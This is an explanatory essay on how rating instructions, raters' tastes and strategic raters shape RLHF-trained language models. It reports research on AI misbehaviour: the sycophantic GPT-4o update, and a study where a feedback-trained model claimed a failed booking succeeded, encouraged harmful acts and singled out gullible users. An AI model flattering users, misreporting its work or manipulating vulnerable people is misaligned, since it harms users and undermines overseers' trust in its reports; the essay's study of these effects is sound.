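The list of risks comes from a companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, or Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It has 31 entries in five groups:

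- eight violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography
- nine forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invading their privacy
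- two failures that matter in sensitive services like medical information, namely grossly inaccurate content and content that is no help to the user

Many developers elsewhere would also forbid much of this. The political entries are the distinctive ones, and "harming the national image" is broad enough to cover a lot of accurate criticism.

The pairs of preferred and rejected answers turn the ban into a reward signal. In one of the standard's own examples, a user asks how to download pirated software. The preferred answer declines, cites Chinese copyright law and suggests buying the software or using a free alternative. The rejected answer says piracy saves a lot of money and offers download addresses.

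When only one of two answers contains a listed risk, the other has to win. When both do, either winner would break the rule, so somebody has to rewrite an answer or drop the pair. Raters can judge accuracy or usefulness for themselves only when neither answer contains a listed risk, and even then they have the written quality criteria to apply.

In the finished dataset, a clean answer is always preferred to a risky one. The Bradley-Terry formula has no finite reward gap for a 100% share, so the reward model can always fit the data slightly better by widening the gap. In practice, the gap stops growing when training ends or some other limit on the scores takes effect. If mistakes remain in 5% of these pairs, the clean answer wins 95% of the time and the gap is ln 19, or about 2.94, roughly seven times the gap produced by a 60% majority. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a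 clean answer by 19 to the tenth power, or about 6 trillion. A model that gave the risky answer 99% of the time before training would almost never give it afterwards.

In a note to their definition of preference data, the drafters explain that reinforcement learning and similar methods use rejected examples to make a model less likely to produce answers like them.

The word "similar" matters because the reward model is trained on which answers won, not on the list of 31 risks. It may learn to give high scores to answers about a protest that are vague or change the subject. The companion standard offers some protection against this. Models should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or harmful content, and answer all others. Developers also need a bank of at least 500 test questions that the model should not refuse, including questions about China's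 political system, image and history. However, an evasive reply might still count as an answer.

The penalty for failed batches probably makes raters cautious too. A rater who isn't sure whether a sentence harms the national image risks little by rejecting it, but approving it could contribute to the batch failing. If many raters reject sentences for this reason, the dataset will be stricter than the rules require.

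A comparison with the April 2024 draft, Standardization Administration of China's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), shows which parts survived consultation.

| Provision | 2024 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Listed risks in preferred answers to safety prompts | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Failure rate that voids a batch of safety data | Over 5% | Over 5% |
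| Recommended share of safety items | At least 30% of fine-tuning data | At least 3% of all rated data |
| Recommended number of items for each risk | None given | At least 200 |
| Knowledge of the law in the raters' examination | Not mentioned | Included |
| Separation of roles within a task | One role per person | Rater and reviewer must differ |
| Rating platforms | Preferably Chinese-made | No preference |

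The political content of the list hardly changed, although the final text moves the list to the companion standard. The drafters asked for less safety data, though the reduction is smaller than the fall from 30% to 3% suggests. The recommended 200 items for each of 31 risks add up to 6,200 if no item counts twice, which is 3% of about 207,000. For any dataset smaller than that, following the recommendation takes more safety data than meeting the 3% share.

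The drafters also changed one of their examples, in which a user planning a trip asks for an introduction to Beijing. In both versions the preferred answer is several paragraphs long. The rejected answer in the draft was short but contained no errors. It called Beijing the capital, one of the country's most important cities, and vibrant, charming and worth a visit. A rater who studied this pair could reasonably have concluded that longer answers should win, though the draft had no rule favoring length. In the final text, the rejected answer tells the user to go to Nanjing instead, with a note that it fails the requirement to be useful.

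The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements*, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China. The provisions on raters are evidence of what the state wants from the people who train models, but not of how many companies actually discard a batch when 6% of it fails.

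### Do instructions change what people choose?

All three cases are about what the people who wrote the rules wanted. Researchers can directly test whether people judge differently under different instructions.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran three studies with a simple delivery game. Participants watched a vehicle take two routes across a grid and chose between them. Everyone first learned the same scoring system, with points awarded for reaching the destination and points deducted for moving. This held people's goals constant, so any difference between randomly assigned groups should come from how the researchers asked for the judgement.

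People can sensibly compare routes in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned along each route, or they can judge how far each route departed from the best available decisions. The researchers call the first measure partial return and the second regret. In the paper's lottery example, winning is better than losing by partial return, but by regret, buying the ticket was a mistake even if it won. The researchers wanted to know whether they could move people towards one of these standards.

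In the first study, the researchers showed participants each route's points or regret on screen, without telling them to use the number. Groups of 39 to 43 people took part. Each display moved choices significantly towards the standard it showed.

The second study is closer to the training raters receive. Participants learned how to calculate one of the two quantities, worked through an example and practised with feedback before judging 50 pairs. Each group had ten people, and both versions again had a significant effect.

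The third study changed only the question, which differed across three groups of nine. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes shifted choices towards points by a small but significant amount, but the decision-making question had no significant effect.

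Two follow-ups suggest that instructions are a less precise tool than these results imply. In one, people learned a standard in the delivery game and then judged routes in a different game, with a spaceship and new scores. Training in points carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that participants were tired from learning a difficult calculation and then a new game, and they note that people's untrained choices were already fairly close to regret. In the other follow-up, the vehicle could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. One question was meant to steer people towards a third standard, based on how good the vehicle's prospects were at the end of the route, but it shifted them significantly towards regret instead.

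Raters who followed the developer's instructions didn't always produce a better reward model, either, so the model could still fail to learn what the developer meant. In the second study, people trained to count points did so, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly because those choices left the underlying scores hard to identify.

The studies used small groups judging routes in a game, where nobody has strong feelings about the right answer. They are good evidence that instructions can change such judgements, but they don't measure how many raters would follow a rule about immigration that they thought was wrong. Explicit training worked better than a reworded question, which seems significant because the Chinese standard calls for extensive training and xAI makes its tutors study a document of examples.

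Older research suggests that the examples in instructions influence what workers write. Before 2022, researchers often blamed odd patterns in crowdsourced datasets on the workers' habits. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) instead studied the instructions for 14 datasets of questions that workers had written for testing language models, and searched each set of instructions for a recurring phrase. On average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one dominant pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions the workers then wrote.

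In one dataset, Quoref, 36% of the sample questions asked for the name of a person or thing in similar words. Workers exaggerated this pattern, using it in about 59% of the questions they wrote. In another dataset, all the examples about the duration of events began with "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions, though there are many other ways to ask this.

A correlation like this could arise because some phrases are natural for a task. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked ten people to write questions from instructions with the examples removed. "How long" then appeared in 38% of the questions about duration, compared with 68% when people saw examples, and the name pattern fell from 32% to 8%. Ten participants is very few, but both differences are large.

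The models also learned the bias. When the researchers trained a model only on questions that followed the dominant patterns, its average score was 55.9 on test questions of the same form and 42.2 on others. A larger model had a smaller gap, scoring 54.5 and 50 respectively.

The workers in these studies wrote questions and did not judge answers, so the result applies to raters only by analogy, but the analogy is close. xAI's "shining examples" and the Chinese standard's paired answers about piracy and Beijing serve the same purpose as the sample questions, and raters may copy features of them that their writers never meant to recommend.

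### When the rules run out

The main objection to this view is that no manual covers everything, so raters have to decide some cases themselves. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that it couldn't predict every input. Instead of writing detailed instructions for each one, it gave raters a few categories to apply to a range of examples.

Raters also have to interpret the rules that do exist. xAI told tutors that Grok should avoid answers claiming both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not", which leaves tutors to decide when that is the case. The Chinese list doesn't define the national image, and OpenAI's advice on controversial topics requires someone to recognise a controversy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues in which raters had substantial discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and often reached different judgements. They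 also cite work by Treiman and colleagues showing that people change their answers when they believe they are training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil norms they want it to have.

These gaps could have large effects even if they are rare. Suppose the rules settle nine prompts out of ten and leave raters to their own taste on the tenth, where 60% prefer the slanted answer. In the calculation for the flawed business plan, a 60% preference raised the chance of the slanted answer from 10% to 86% with β at 0.1. Clear rules for the other nine prompts would not necessarily reduce that figure, although a reward model may apply some of what it learned from them to the tenth.

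Defenders of the view can reply that the developer decides how long a gap stays open. OpenAI held weekly meetings with its reviewers to answer their questions and clarify the guidance. According to Kopytoff, it updated the guidelines in December 2022, using what it had learned from ChatGPT's recent release. Under the Chinese standard, an arbitrator settles disputes between raters, and everyone must be retrained after a substantial change in the rules. A developer that finds an unwanted lean in its model can write a new rule against it, and if it does nothing, it has in effect chosen to keep the lean.

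This reply is convincing for the gaps that people notice. For example, a rater who can't tell whether a topic is controversial can ask about it at the next meeting. But nothing prompts a rater to ask when the more flattering answer simply seems better to them, and if the other raters agree, the arbitrator never sees the pair.

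## The view that raters' unstated preferences decide

On this view, raters' unstated preferences, such as a liking for confident or agreeable answers, shape a model more than the rating manual does. The manual's rules mostly cover what an answer may say, and in many pairs both answers are allowed, so raters choose by taste. These preferences can affect a rater's choice on any subject, while a rule about headaches matters only when somebody asks about a headache. If nearly all raters share a preference, hiring more raters won't cancel it out.

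How well rules work also depends on what raters can perceive. A rater who is instructed to prefer the accurate answer but can't check the facts will pick the one that seems accurate. If confident wording makes an answer seem accurate, a rater can follow the rule and still reward confidence. Written rules also don't guide the ratings of people who press thumbs-up in an app, since they haven't read any manual.

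### Agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for unstated preferences in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used these features to predict the crowdworkers' choices and got 71.3% right on pairs held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

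With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. Even six points can matter, since winning 56% of comparisons is enough to raise an answer from 10% of a model's output to about 55% when β is 0.1.

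But users are often right, and then a good answer will agree with them. To separate agreement from accuracy, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that endorsed the mistake and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the answers that endorsed those beliefs did not flatter them. The researchers had also picked each wrong answer as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts. So the experiment probably measures how well people spot a persuasive falsehood more than how much they enjoy agreement.

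The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it preferred the sycophantic answer only 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions. Much of that 95% may therefore reflect a preference for explanations.

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether answers that agreed with the user were right to do so. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They used this method on HH-RLHF, public votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from five countries. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

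| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. So raters did prefer agreement, but much of that preference appears where the user was right. More worryingly, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured, by 23.4 points, answers that went along with invalid claims about morals and relationships.

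The three datasets also differ in how their judgements were collected. Chatbot Arena's voters picked whatever they liked, while Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about diverse values, which may have made them more careful about endorsing a bad claim. If so, the developer can partly control how much this taste matters by choosing whom to ask and how.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found a similar lean towards sycophancy in the chosen answers used to train three open models. However, most of the models' sycophancy was already present before that stage of training.

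### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed in training. The company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed the handling of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour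 more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but the updated model was sycophantic anyway. This is probably the best evidence that people's unstated preferences can override a developer's rules.

The same preferences affected the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reaction. A developer that relies on users' approval both to train a model and to check it is unlikely to notice this kind of problem.

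OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from that signal. Someone who thinks that developers decide could fairly point out that OpenAI chose to add the signal and set its weight, although the company clearly didn't intend the result. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

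### Confidence

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They first asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, and another group to mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, far more than factual errors did.

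They then used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers themselves carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

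The crowdworkers were told to mark false statements regardless of what the request said. They seem to have tried to apply this rule but misjudged which statements were false. The researchers think precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable raters could partly reduce such errors, so better rules may still help. But telling raters only to "be accurate" leaves most of the problem unsolved.

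Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. This doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more assertive. The researchers also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. That fits the idea that training on human preferences makes models sound more confident, but the models differed in many other ways.

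### Length and layout

Compar:IA is a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its votes. They reconstructed the text each voter could see at the time and accounted for differences in model quality.

Answers with more bold text won more often, even after the researchers accounted for length, other formatting and vocabulary. One standard deviation more bold text (a typical difference between two answers) was associated with 11% better odds of winning, which would mean winning 52.6% of the time in an otherwise even contest. The odds were 16.8% better with more varied vocabulary and 8.3% better with greater length, but length overlaps so heavily with formatting and one of the vocabulary measures that its figure is hard to interpret on its own.

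These differences were large enough to change which models looked best. When the researchers adjusted the website's ranking for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places. But judging by outside tests, the adjusted ranking measured ability no better than the original. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text can make it easier to use, so the votes can't show how much of the effect of presentation is bias.

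Nobody gave these voters a manual, so the results reflect untrained preferences more than the habits of professional raters. A developer could tell its raters to ignore bold text, and some would probably manage it. Replacing the raters with a language model may not help. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested models that hold spoken conversations, human judges had a 12.9% bias towards longer responses, compared with 17.3% for the AI judges.

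### Differences between groups

Some preferences vary between groups of people, so their influence on the model depends on whom the developer hires to rate answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filters so that people would find some of them objectionable.

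- Men rated answers 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated them 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than younger people did.

These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than differences in points, which would be smaller. Raters from the same group also often disagreed about which answers were toxic, and 85% of all comparisons between people judging the same answer involved some disagreement.

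The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar, at 4.7 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.4 points. Each effect was limited to the category being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not change emotional awareness.

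GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini and the experts may have shared one group's idea of emotional awareness. If so, a lower score for a model trained on ratings from Black or conservative raters would partly mean that the model had learned a different standard. The differences in scores are therefore stronger evidence that a group's preferences carry over into a model than that one group produces better models.

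How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, but training on the majority's view of each answer reduced it by only 0.158. That difference is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. Since averaging also leaves only one score per answer, the larger amount of data probably wasn't the main reason that keeping every rating worked better than a majority vote. A developer with a varied workforce can therefore lose much of what its minorities contribute by taking a majority vote.

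### Users who are easily swayed

A paid rater is usually anonymous to the model, but a user may have told it a lot about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model can use such information to win approval. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 and had other language models play the users. After each conversation, the simulated user gave a positive or negative rating. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with more users.

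In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the model negatively when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them.

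The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible. Only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and the background descriptions of those users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

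If the model had been forced to treat everyone alike, feedback from the other 98% of users would have outweighed feedback from this small group. But the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, and here the prompt included a description of the user. When that user was easily swayed, harmful encouragement earned the higher reward nearly every time. The model could therefore get the highest total reward only by treating the two kinds of user differently. This could happen without any of these users wanting a harmful model or knowing that they were training one.

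Williams and colleagues found this hard to prevent. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lying, but the trained model began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the problem, because the harmful behaviour appeared only with certain users.

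The study used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to sway. It shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how much of it a real company would receive. Later work makes it more plausible that a model could single people out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training. OpenAI also reported that memory of earlier conversations had made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

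### Are these biases or just tastes?

Many people like a kind answer with clear headings, and a company that sells a chatbot has good reason to provide one. Calling every such preference a bias implies that someone else knows better than users what they should like.

Research on personal advice gives this objection some support. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. These raters apparently liked tact without wanting the model to accept a doubtful premise. *FIGS* (2026) argues that *ELEPHANT*'s measure of validation is too broad, since it flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply.

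In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, which suggests that they knew what they were choosing.

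One reply is that people can't always see how an enjoyable answer affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a chatbot's reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the sycophantic model more. They also became more convinced that they were in the right. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones. The other person in the conflict, who might have wanted an apology, did not rate the responses.

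It would help to know whether people want agreement or only warmth. A model that corrects people kindly can satisfy them if they want only warmth, but it will lose some approval if they want agreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. In a separate test, it gave the right final answer 81.9% of the time after repeated pressure from a user, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet participants rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and trusted it less than the ordinary version.

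The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the change in tone or the change in agreement. They found that making the model more sycophantic than its ordinary version did not significantly raise its ratings. The demand for flattery may have a limit, and ordinary models may already have reached it.

Even a reasonable preference can have a bad effect once a reward model generalises from it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many users who are right, raters have good reason to prefer responses that agree with the user, but the model may still learn that agreement is good in general. It could then agree with users who are wrong, even if the raters chose correctly in every pair.

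### Weighting judgements by likely bias

If some judgements are more prone to bias than others, a developer could give them less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a number $b$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(b\,[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]\big), \qquad b = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

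The number $b$, which the paper calls β, represents how rational the rater's choice was. It is unrelated to the KL penalty. When $b$ is near 1, the formula works as usual. When $b$ is near 0, the formula treats the choice as almost random, and the reward model learns little from it. $D$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold $\theta$ sets where the weight starts to drop sharply, and $k$ sets how sharply it drops.

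In a well-known psychology problem, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three raters make this mistake and one doesn't. With $k$ at 10 and $\theta$ at 0.5, a judge that gives the mistaken choices a $D$ of 0.8 and the correct one a $D$ of 0.2 weights each mistaken choice at about 0.05 and the correct one at about 0.95. If the two answers start with equal rewards, the three mistaken choices together push the reward model about 0.14 units toward the wrong answer, while the correct choice pushes it about 0.95 units toward the right one.

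The estimate depends on both the question and the rater's answer. If it depended only on the question, the method would also discount the one rater who got the Linda problem right, whose judgement is especially valuable.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice problems designed to trigger cognitive biases. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these choices in the ordinary way picked the correct answer only 1.8% of the time, so training had exaggerated the raters' bias. A model trained with the new weights was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Giving every choice the same lower weight didn't help, as expected, because a constant $b$ only changes the scale of the rewards.

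The results depended heavily on the judge. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which it did little better than guessing. This limits the method's usefulness, because if a language model can already recognise the biased answer so reliably, a developer might get much of the benefit simply by asking it to judge the pairs.

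It is also unclear how well the method would work on real raters' preferences. It was tested on problems with correct answers, and there is no correct amount of warmth or bold text. A judge that counted all warmth as bias would train the model to be cold, and one that favoured long answers might fail to detect the same preference in raters. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. Their defence is that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That is a good defence for the Linda problem, but a rater who prefers a kind answer to a blunt one hasn't made that sort of mistake, and somebody would still have to decide how much the choice should count.

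## The view that a determined few can steer the result

A preference for warm answers or bold text can change a model without anyone intending it, but some researchers worry more about people who set out to change it deliberately. Training can turn a small bias into a strong one, as the example of the determined 10% showed, so someone who wants a particular result may need only a few people to help.

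A rater might exaggerate a real opinion so that it counts for more. A rater or an outsider might submit judgements they know to be false, which researchers call preference poisoning. The organiser, who decides who judges what, might get the result they want even if every rater is honest.

### Raters who exaggerate

Exaggeration can pay because of the way the Bradley-Terry model combines people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to a mixed group's pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman. With $m$ candidate answers to a prompt, the Borda count of answer $y$ is its average share of wins against the others:

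$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The fit is as good as possible when no change to any single reward would improve it. At that point, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its average observed share of wins:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

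The predicted chance rises with the reward, so the answer with more wins must have the higher reward.

Suppose three raters compare four answers to a question about nuclear power. One answer is enthusiastic, one balanced, one critical and one a refusal. Each rater judges all six pairs, and an answer gets a point for each comparison it wins. This is the Borda count on a different scale. Ana ranks the enthusiastic answer first and the balanced one second. Ben and Carl rank the balanced answer first.

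| Answer | Ana, honest | Ben | Carl | Total | Ana, exaggerating | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Balanced | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Critical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If everyone is honest, the balanced answer wins by 8 points to 7. Ana can change the result by lying in two of her six comparisons, saying she prefers both the critical answer and the refusal to the balanced answer. The enthusiastic answer then wins by 7 points to 6, although Ben and Carl still prefer the balanced one.

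Ana's two lies move the enthusiastic answer's fitted reward from 0.69 below the balanced answer's to 0.44 above it. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1. After training on honest judgements, it would give the balanced answer about 1,000 times as often as the enthusiastic one. With Ana's lies in the data, it would instead give the enthusiastic answer about 78 times as often as the balanced one.

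Ana moves the enthusiastic answer further ahead of the balanced one by one point if she is honest and by three points if she exaggerates. So on this question, a group of exaggerators could have as much influence as an honest group three times its size.

The Borda count can also override a majority when everyone reports their preferences honestly. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people out of five rank red first, green second and blue last, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins by 7 points to 6, though most people prefer blue to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures. If one of blue's supporters falsely ranked red last, red and blue would tie. If two did, blue would win, so misreporting doesn't always give a minority more than its share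 and can instead give the majority what it wants.

Whether Ana's trick works depends on how the developer handles disagreement. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the raters' choices on each pair of answers to the majority's choice. The reward model then approximates the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. The balanced answer still beats every other answer by two votes to one, so Ana gains nothing by lying. But keeping only the majority's choice also discards much of what minorities contribute, as Ali and colleagues found with toxicity ratings.

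The theorem applies to an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable reward for every answer. Real raters see only a few of the possible pairs, and a real reward model scores answers by features they share. Ana would also need a rough idea of what the other raters think and which answers are close rivals, and many raters know much less. The contractor Katya, for example, didn't know whose model she was training. But work by Treiman and colleagues suggests that people adjust their answers when they believe they are training a system, even without working out the voting theory.

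### What a strategyproof method can guarantee

A method of combining judgements is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting a preference. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether RLHF could have this property and still serve its raters well. They assumed that each rater values an answer as a weighted sum of its qualities, using personal weights, and that the developer wants the highest average value across raters.

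They began with an existing method that maximises this average. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. The first of two answers scores ½ on both qualities, and the second scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the first answer wins, because its total value to them is 1 and the second answer's is ¾. But the rater who likes brevity can pretend to dislike warmth as strongly as the other rater likes it. The two opinions on warmth then cancel out and the second answer wins. The dishonest rater's benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the other rater's falls from ½ to 0.

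Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make this method's result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the rater overstates a preference about a quality nobody really cares about.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ raters can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average value. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which roughly implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule fails when everyone else disagrees with that rater, and the second fails when both options are bad.

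Their own method, which is based on the median, avoids this limit by adding assumptions and allowing a small incentive to lie. Suppose five raters put weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on warmth. If the last rater claims 50 instead of 5, the average rises from 3 to 12, but the median stays at 3.

The method first estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each quality. Finally, it scores each possible policy using the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow, and picks the policy with the highest score. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

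$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss to the group} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of qualities, $n$ the number of comparisons per rater and $k$ the number of raters. $\kappa$ is smaller when the rater's comparisons are informative about every policy that training might produce. $\kappa^{*}$ measures the same thing for the best policy alone, using the rater whose data covers it worst. The loss is the gap between the method's result and the best achievable average.

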